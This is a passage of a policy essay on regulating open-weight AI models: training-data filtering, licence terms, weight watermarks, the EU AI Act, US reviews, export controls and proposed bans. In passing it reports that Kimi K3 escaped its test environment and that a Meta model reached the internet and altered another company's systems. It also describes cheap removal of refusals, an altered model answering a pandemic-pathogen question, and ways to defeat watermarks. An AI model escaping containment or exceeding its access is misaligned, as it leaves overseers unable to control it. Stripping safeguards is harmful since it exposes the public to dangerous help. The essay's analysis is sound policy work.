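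A developer could still filter narrower material, such as working malware, out of the training data. This might slow down beginners, but an AI agent could look up much of what it lacked. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. For now, a developer worried about hacking has more reason to rely on deciding whether and how to release a model than on filtering its training data.

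Even in biology, a developer may have to remove a lot of training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a niche topic. Removing most of virology would make a model safer but much less useful to a vaccine researcher. The researcher could supply papers with each question or retrain the model, but an attacker could do the same.

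### What to publish with the weights

A developer can tell people what it tested and give them tools to use the model safely, even though it can't guarantee how a downloaded copy will behave after someone changes it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends detailed documentation and offers a checklist of questions about how a developer managed the risks. Tse and colleagues also recommend releasing a safety classifier and evaluation data.

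| What to publish | What people can do with it |
|---|---|
| Results for dangerous abilities before and after hostile retraining | Judge the danger of altered copies as well as the original |
| What kinds of data the filter removed, how much, and how the developer checked it | Compare filters and find likely gaps |
| How much retraining each safeguard survived, and which attacks the testers used | Repeat the test with better attacks |
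| A classifier with recommended settings | Build an app with some protection against accidents |
| Known weaknesses, prohibited uses and an address for reports | Avoid unsuitable uses and report new failures |

The developer should withhold the dangerous documents it filtered out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published their models and filtering code but not the removed documents, because these would make it easier to restore what the model lacks. Outside auditors should still have enough access to check the developer's results, including by altering the weights. The UK AI Security Institute rates such audits and training data curation as two of the most important measures for open-weight models.

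Better documentation would also help researchers with the 16 problems that Casper and colleagues set out. These fall into five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies and their effects.

Much is still unknown about filtering training data. Filters have to work in many languages and on images as well as text, since one that catches a fact in English may miss it in Russian or in a diagram. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can combine scattered pieces of information, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge from documents that look harmless individually.

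Filtering mistakes are also slow and costly to correct. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the training run is finished, and may then have to retrain the model. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will be tempted to apply unlearning afterwards and publish anyway. Buyers and regulators should therefore ask to see how the finished model performed under attack, whatever filter the company used.

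## Enforcing rules on copies nobody can recall

A regulator may learn only after a model is published that its data filter failed, or that anyone can easily remove its refusals. By then the regulator can't order every copy repaired, but it can still give orders to particular companies and people. Those orders do very little to destroy the copies, but rather more to limit what most people do with them.

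### Deleting 99% of the copies

Suppose people have downloaded a model 100,000 times, and the developer then finds a serious danger and asks them all to delete it. Even if they deleted 99% of the copies, far more than anyone could expect, 1,000 would remain, and somebody could use any one of them to put the model back online.

If each remaining holder has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the file again, the chance that at least one of them does is

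1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63

Getting that chance below 5% would mean deleting about 99.95% of the copies, leaving no more than 51. The real odds would be worse, because the people who ignore the request will include those who want the model for something harmful.

Ordinary use is much easier to reach. Suppose the same model handles a billion requests a month and 90% of them go through five cloud hosts. Orders to those five companies could, within a day, cut off 900 million requests a month without deleting any private copies. These numbers are invented too, but use of the largest models is probably concentrated because they are hard to run, though easy to copy. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 fits on a one-terabyte drive and takes about 17 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. But the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to work at full capacity, according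 to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026).

Stopping 90% of the use may stop far less than 90% of the harm, though. If 10,000 of the billion requests are harmful and are as likely as the rest to run on hosts, the orders stop 9,000 of them. If attackers expect this and run 80% of their requests on their own machines, the orders stop 2,000. Rules for hosts therefore work best against accidents and casual misuse.

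### Six places to apply a rule

| Who has to obey | Who can reach them | What a rule can achieve | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Its home government, and countries where it does business | Tests, changes or no publication | Developers elsewhere |
| Repository | Its home government, and courts | Removed files, checks on uploaders | File-sharing networks, foreign repositories |
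| Cloud host | Governments where it has computers or customers | Suspended service, usage records, customer checks | Foreign hosts, private computers |
| Chip supplier | Governments of the countries that make the chips | Fewer large clusters in the wrong hands | Chips already sold or smuggled, small models |
| Business using the model | Its customers, regulators and courts | Disclosure, or a different model | Firms that don't know what their suppliers use |
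| Individual user | Police, once they have a suspect | Punishment for harmful acts | Anyone nobody suspects |

Only the developer can affect every copy of a model, and only before the first download. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main points of control after that.

A host could check customers' identities and watch for misuse, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models. Some American proposals go further. A September essay in Lawfare describes an effort to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions.

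Making hosts liable for ignoring misuse gives them a reason to keep records and act on them. If a host is instead liable for offering a Chinese model at all, it has a reason to drop the model however carefully it supervises its customers, and some of those customers will move to a host that supervises nobody.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* would move control to chips because they are the only item in the chain that an inspector can physically count. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more doubtful. It says that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened this chokepoint, and it expects people to get round any single point of control. It suggests several layers of control instead, including thresholds on the computing power used for training and limits on access to running models. The release of GLM-5.3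 supports this doubt, since Z.ai published the weights with instructions for running the model on Ascend chips, which are made by the Chinese company Huawei. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but they do much less to restrict a finished one that can run on chips people already own.

Police usually act against people who misuse a model only after the harm is done. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators may be able to identify such an attacker from a host's records if the attacker rents the model, but they have to find the attacker's computer if the model is a private copy.

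### The condition in GLM-5.3's licence

Developers set their own rules for a model in its licence. GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT licence nearly word for word, but Blanco found one added condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Selling access means letting others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, weights or training data. The condition exempts companies that build the model into specific features of a finished product and those that only pass requests to a host run by another company.

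This condition is probably enforceable. Companies of that size have lawyers, public accounts and a reputation to protect, and Z.ai can see whether they offer its model. But the condition is an odd choice if its purpose is safety, because it requires a large cloud company with a big security team to get Z.ai's approval and exempts a careless host with a thousandth of the revenue. A criminal who already risks prison for the crime itself also has no reason to worry about breaching the licence on a private copy.

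The condition also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, so more than four in five of those downloads came without the condition.

Z.ai alone decides what its review covers, which gives a Chinese company some say over how the largest American clouds sell its model. The House chairmen see new licence terms of this kind as a source of commercial leverage. They fear that models that are cheap to adopt will become expensive once companies depend on them. The wording is consistent with either a commercial or a safety motive, but the safety motive would be more credible if Z.ai published what a company has to do to pass the review.

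### Taking files down and tracing copies

A repository can remove a model's page in minutes. It can also block the same file from being uploaded again by rejecting any file with the same hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. To take down GLM-5.3 thoroughly in early September, a repository would have had to find the 40 altered versions listed on the model's page and any others whose uploaders had not named the original.

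Investigators can look for unnamed copies with provenance techniques, which infer which base model a copy descends from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an investigator can compare a suspicious model with known ones and look for an improbably close match. Tse and colleagues also describe work to map public repositories into a searchable atlas of related models.

A developer can make the match easier to prove by hiding a watermark in the weights. In a simple version, it picks a million weights, gives each a secret random plus or minus sign, and shifts each weight up or down accordingly by 1% of the typical weight's size. To check a copy, it multiplies each of these weights by its sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model, the results mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around √1,000,000 = 1,000 times the typical weight's size, either positive or negative.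 In a marked copy, the shifts all increase the total, adding 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 times that size. A total ten times larger than chance would normally produce is convincing evidence, and light fine-tuning hardly changes it.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units inside the network. This moves the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so an investigator has to realign them before checking them. They can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which produces weights that never had the watermark. Tse and colleagues judge that people can defeat both provenance methods and weight watermarks with some effort, but that these still make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards.

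A watermark of this kind identifies the model, not the person. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers could mark each researcher's copy differently and trace a leak to its source, but everyone who downloads a public release gets the same file. Checking for the watermark also requires access to the weights, so it can't find a copy on a private disk. The watermark is probably most useful to repositories, which can spot renamed uploads, and to buyers, who can check whether a supplier's "own" model is really somebody else's.

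### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most developed binding rules for developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, including by offering it for direct download. The duties fall on the developer that uploads a model, not on the repository that stores it.

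Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Whether or not they publish the weights, providers of these models must evaluate and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the model, but it still matters before publication.

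A developer can also lose the exemption because of its licence conditions. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that, for example, restrict use to research or impose limits once a service reaches a certain number of users. GLM-5.3's $10 billion condition looks close enough to these that Z.ai could not safely rely on the exemption for the full model. Blanco similarly concludes that the condition fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it makes one kind of use depend on Z.ai's permission. Z.ai has a better case for exempting GLM-5.3-Flash, provided that model poses no systemic risk.

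Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

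The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers could comply fully, but one that has released the weights could not recall the copies others have downloaded. The Commission would then have to turn to companies still serving the model in Europe.

The Act is weakest against someone who alters a published model. Such a person becomes a provider only if the changes are significant, and the Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough test, that changes are significant if they used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200 and uses a tiny fraction of that compute, yet it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes to the model.

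### The American review and the House report

The United States has relied more on executive decisions than on legislation. The White House issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, and its voluntary testing framework followed in August. According to MacCarthy (2026), *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese ones and those of American companies such as Meta. This is hard to confirm because the framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

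MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. If the exclusion is real, only companies that host their models face this pressure, not those that publish the weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a tester's mistake during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would then escape the review. This is backwards for enforcement, because officials can ask for changes to a hosted model at any time but to a published one only before release.

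The House chairmen are more worried about Chinese models that American companies already use. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. The investigation drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also examined whether American companies had to choose between costly American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

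The chairmen compare Chinese open weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take years and cost billions. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

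The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model requires no new radio masts, and the chairmen themselves estimate that replacing adapted models would take months. But they are right that a model is harder to find than a mast, since a company can download it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy.

A procurement ban is still one of the easier rules to enforce. The government can make suppliers declare which models they use and refuse to pay those that won't, so it doesn't have to find every copy. It can demand the same declarations from the suppliers' suppliers, and compare weights when a declaration looks doubtful. A supplier that lies risks losing its contracts, and perhaps prosecution for fraud. The ban would not stop attackers, because they aren't seeking federal contracts.

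The report has no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on it. Congress was already considering a milder measure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but leave companies free to choose between them.

### Where export controls can work

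American export controls have so far largely spared published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control, 4E091, on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models with published weights. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they had used more than the rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Under that second exemption, the rule covers fewer closed models each time the best open-weight models improve. If officials judged models by ability and open models stayed four to seven months behind, the rule would stop covering a closed model about half a year after its release.

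The rule matters less than it might because the Commerce Department isn't enforcing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The Trump administration also seemed to reject controls on open-weight models. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted the United States to export such models rather than ban them.

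Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. This avoids the common mistake of treating the controls as either a complete answer or useless. The difficulty is identifying the right chokepoints.

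The clearest candidate for enforcement is an American developer that hasn't yet published its model. A licence requirement at that stage could delay or prevent the release, and the government would know whom to fine. A second is the sale of advanced chips to companies that train or serve models abroad, although Chatham House describes leaks there. A third is access to American cloud computers, though the law there is less settled, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed. Published weights cross borders, so they fit the traditional idea of an export much better than hosted models do, but the January 2025 rule did not cover them.

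Export controls can't retrieve a file that people in other countries already have, and they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own work. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. The list didn't prevent the release because it restricts only what American companies may supply to Z.ai.

Just Security points out that controls on publication would also end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models. This is hard to dispute for models already in circulation, but less persuasive for an unreleased American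 model, where a control could still work.

### Beijing's choice

The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China's government is best placed to stop the next one. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking, has since been released too.

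The Chinese government has embraced open models without deciding how much risk it will accept from them. In July, China's leader Xi Jinping called for the country to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as settled policy. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI gives equal emphasis to development and security.

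China strictly regulates AI services hosted within the country, especially their political content, but leaves much more to developers when they publish weights. A national standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. A Chinese company may take this advice more seriously than an American company would, given what the government could do next, but the advice doesn't bind someone who downloads the model in Brazil.

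Publishing weights also has large advantages for China. It spreads Chinese technology, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and lets developers with few advanced chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would outweigh these advantages, because online life in China is closely monitored and the best models are expensive to run. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to trigger a change in policy.

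Beijing may also restrict its models for other reasons. The House chairmen cite reports that it has considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Such a limit could stop future releases, and so do more to keep dangerous weights out of circulation than any order from Washington could. It would also leave foreign companies without the next version they had been counting on.

### What a ban would require

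A ban on open-weight models would involve several steps, though people often discuss it as a single act. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma examine what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control its own digital systems. Considered step by step, a narrow ban on a few dangerous models looks possible, but a general ban looks very hard.

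The government would first have to define what it was banning. A list of names would miss renamed copies, so the ban would have to cover models derived from a listed one, and officials would have to decide how much fine-tuning, merging or retraining makes a model new. A ban based on what models can do would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to test thousands of models, including altered versions. A workable law would probably combine the two, requiring tests for the few models near the frontier and provenance checks for models derived from them.

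In the United States, the ban would also have to survive in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless. When speech is involved, American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. An order to a cloud company to stop running a model for customers might be easier to defend, because it restricts a service rather than the file itself.

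Orders to repositories and hosts come next. Existing users would need time to switch. Defenders and researchers would need exemptions, because otherwise the ban would stop Hugging Face from investigating a break-in while the intruder would still have a copy. Penalizing private possession would require evidence of what people keep on their own disks. Police could rarely get that evidence without searching computers, which most countries allow only on suspicion of a crime.

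The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects legitimate American companies to lose access while bad actors abroad download the weights. MacCarthy replies that societies ban guns and child abuse material even though some people break those laws, and that a ban could apply to Hugging Face and to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Dangerous models would go underground, and ordinary companies would not want to seek them out there.

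MacCarthy is right that driving a model underground would greatly reduce its use, as the example of the five hosts shows. But the claim that bad actors would have to go through these companies is too strong. They could get the file from a friend or a file-sharing network, and a well-funded group could run it on its own hardware or rent foreign computers. The comparison with guns is also flawed, because police can seize a gun and nobody can make a thousand copies of it overnight.

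MacCarthy accepts that the main gap in enforcement is companies and computers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes to close it by cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. MacCarthy would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

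That incentive is strongest for companies that earn money from American customers. It is weak for a developer that gives its model away, and absent for one whose government wants the model to spread. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable 5 order shows how little one country's rules constrain a publisher in another. An agreement would have to include every country where a developer can build such a model, and more countries are likely to qualify as training becomes cheaper.

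A country that bans a model also affects users abroad. If Washington ordered Hugging Face to remove one, a hospital in Kenya that relied on the site for corrected versions would lose access to them, even though it had broken no Kenyan law. It could keep running the copy it had, or turn to a Chinese repository such as ModelScope. Other governments may respond by storing important models themselves, which would make the next ban harder to enforce.

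### Rules that bind and rules that state a norm

A rule is enforceable if someone can identify who must obey it, detect violations, and impose a penalty that matters. By this standard, a procurement ban and a host's duty to stop serving a listed model are enforceable against companies within reach. So are the EU's duties on developers with European business. If Z.ai had no offices or paying customers in Europe, the Commission could still fine it but might never collect.

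A demand that everyone delete their copies fails on all three counts. So does a licence's ban on certain uses when the user is anonymous and offline. If removing a model's refusals were banned, officials could enforce the ban against a company that sells altered copies under its own name, but they would rarely hear about someone who removed the refusals at home.

Unenforceable rules can still be useful. Most companies follow the law even when nobody is inspecting them, and a bank's lawyers will not approve a model the government has declared illegal. A clear ban gives a repository grounds to delete an upload without waiting for proof of harm, and gives prosecutors an additional charge when they seize a computer for another reason. Lawmakers make a mistake when they rely on such a rule to stop the few people it was written for. If a model is so dangerous that 1,000 surviving copies would be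 intolerable, a deletion order comes too late, and the money is better spent repairing the systems those copies could attack.

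## Judging how far control should go

A rule can be easy to enforce and still be a bad idea. A government could order the large AI companies to check people's passports before letting them use a model that can find software flaws, and the companies would probably obey. Whether the government should give that order depends on what the check would prevent, what people would lose, and who could stop officials from misusing the records.

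### Testing a passport check

Five questions cover most of what matters about a proposed control, and the passport check does badly on them.

| Question | Answer for the passport check |
|---|---|
| Does it prevent a serious harm? | Only partly. It would put off casual criminals, but others would use stolen identities |
| Does it still work when similar models exist elsewhere? | Poorly. Anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3 without showing a passport |
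| Would something milder do? | Probably. Hosts could check only people who want to build exploits |
| Who bears the cost? | People without passports, and people with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Who checks the controller? | Nobody, unless the law limits who can see the records |

The answers can't be added up into a score. A control isn't worth even a small burden if every attacker can avoid it by switching models, but a very burdensome control might be justified if it prevented an epidemic.

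Some controls also need better evidence than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan call a government's action more "extraordinary" the more it responds to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They don't rule out such actions, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. The passport check would restrict millions of people who had done nothing wrong, so the possibility that it might help would not be enough to justify it.

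### What a delay is worth

Open-weight models have been matching the best hosted ones within months, so keeping a dangerous model private usually only delays the spread of its abilities. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If attackers get a similar model after *t* months, the share of flaws still open is

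0.5<sup>*t*/2</sup>

After four months, 25% of the flaws are still open, and after seven months about 9% are. The three extra months therefore leave attackers with nearly two thirds fewer open flaws.

This formula depends only on the ratio between the delay and the repair time, so repairing software twice as fast does as much good as doubling the delay. A government that can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model can still pay people to fix software faster.

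Defenders are less safe than the percentages suggest, because an attacker may need only one open flaw. If a hospital's systems contain 20 of these flaws and each has a 9% chance of still being open after seven months, the chance that at least one is open is about 84%. After a year, it would still be about 27%. New code also brings new flaws, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

### Glasswing's repairs

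Project Glasswing, which gave defenders Mythos Preview first, is the closest to a real trial of this idea. Outsiders can follow only the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Reported but not patched |
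|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over this period, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. The backlog tripled.

The 629 patches are a better measure than the 217 fixes that VulnCheck counted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Dividing either number by the 37,966 findings, as VulnCheck did, is also unfair, because most of those are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, and maintainers can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

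That is still much slower than in the invented example. Even if all 532 patches made after 22 May fixed flaws reported by that date, the number of those flaws still open fell only from 1,499 to 967. At that rate, halving the number would take about eight and a half months, so 72% would remain open after four months and 57% after seven.

This is a rough estimate because some reports don't need a fix. Anthropic sent many of them without an independent check, often because maintainers asked for everything at once. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of these reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. The six he had confirmed were of low severity. If other projects had similar results, maintainers are repairing real flaws faster than estimated,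 but also spending a lot of time on false alarms.

Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, and that business customers had used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These figures show that a paid team can repair far more than a volunteer who receives reports from strangers, but without the number of flaws still open, we can't tell how quickly the backlog shrank.

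Careful reporting seems to help volunteers too. KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search, and says it reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80% of those flaws now have fixes. It checked every finding before reporting it and included proof. This is a publisher's account of its own service at a tiny scale, but it suggests that Anthropic could get more flaws fixed by sending fewer, better reports.

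Attackers have made little recorded use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, which was the project's purpose, or that some attacks went unnoticed.

Defenders are also getting less time to fix flaws. Security researchers traditionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because other models increasingly find the same ones. This is reasonable if attackers will soon know about a flaw anyway. But if a maintainer can't produce a fix in 30 days, publication would reveal the flaw to attackers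 who hadn't found it. The deadline may matter less than Anthropic's plans to include a patch with its reports where possible and to agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

### When resilience can replace restriction

Fixing software is an example of adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. The paper compares adaptation to building flood defences while others try to cut carbon emissions. Its framework follows a harm from a model's development, through the model's spread and use, to the first damage and the wider consequences. Controls on models act at the start of this chain, and adaptation acts later.

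A criminal might use AI to write convincing e-mails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can *avoid* some attacks by keeping staff contact details off the internet. It can *defend* itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files, so that most of the e-mails fail. If one succeeds, the company can *remedy* the damage, for example with false documents it planted earlier among the real ones. These measures work whichever model the criminal used.

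Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They admit this can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and open-weight models are expected to improve faster than that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the delay between closed and open models an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying dangerous releases and forecasting abilities earlier. But Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

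Toner illustrates this with uranium. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Limits on a particular ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, have the same problem, but limits on the most advanced models avoid it because only a few companies can build those models at any one time.

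Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to the second case when it built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had already released as GLM-5.2.

Resilience can replace restriction once the defences are in place, not just planned, and the attacks that still succeed are survivable. For hacking, a well-funded bank may already meet this standard because it installs fixes quickly and can restore its records, but a rural hospital with old equipment probably doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan strongly favour resilience over restriction, but they admit that resilience needs many institutions to work together and that the American government is bad at this.

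Biology is a harder case because one successful attack could kill far more people than a stolen database. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can also invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. But these defences have to be much better before anyone relaxes the controls on models. For images of child abuse, no patch can protect a child from someone who makes them at home, and police can act only after they find the offender. Keeping such images, and the ability to make them, out of image generators is still the best protection.

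Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and shared standards for releasing models should reinforce one another. This is sensible, but a release standard should take account only of defences people have already installed, not those they have promised.

### Five positions on publishing weights

Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable models private. Their best argument is that a developer can later release a model it withheld but can't recall one it published. Tests of the original model also reveal little about the altered versions that people will make. The obvious objection is that someone else will soon publish a similar model. A column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should improve their security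 instead. Toh and Jain could reply that a temporary advantage still helps defenders. That reply is convincing for a developer well ahead of the field but weak for the third company to publish a model with the same ability.

MacCarthy would review open and closed models alike. A developer's business decision to publish a model doesn't make its dangerous abilities safer, and open models can misbehave too. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Critics object that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI demonstrated this by asking an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model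 on their answers. A better reply is that reviewers should remove the safeguards before they test the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, holds the developer responsible for training and release, the repository for showing where files came from, the app builder for what the system may do, and the user for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers all have separate duties. Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but expected one to do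 so eventually.

Under this standard, clear evidence may come too late. If testers can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, some dangerous models will pass. Buytaert also leaves fraud and ordinary abuse out of "catastrophic" harm, so a government could never block a model on those grounds, however many victims there were. A supporter can answer that test results count as evidence, so nobody has to wait for a disaster, and that a lower standard would let officials block a model on a hunch. This answer seems right for most models. But for the few that might help someone cause an epidemic, requiring "clear evidence" before blocking a release is too strict, because nobody can reverse a release.

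Nvidia and the more than 230 signatories of the industry letter want weights to stay open by default. Open models let small companies compete with large ones and let users keep control of their own systems. If American companies had to stop publishing weights, users would have more reason to choose Chinese models. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but says this is no reason to exempt open models from safety reviews. Supporters of openness can reply that reviews tend to turn into bans, especially when officials don't publish the rules. This is a fair criticism of secretive reviews, but it is also an argument for better rules.

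Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, accepted in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases if it followed a transparent process set out in law. According to Buytaert, Amodei has denied wanting to ban open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a power to block releases would keep growing, and they ask its supporters where it would end, and whether it would cover every new model or the movement of researchers between countries. The strongest reply is that the American government already blocks models, as it did in June, without having to publish a standard or its evidence. A good law would limit that power as well as grant it, since a vague law would make the existing power permanent.

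### What each side stands to gain

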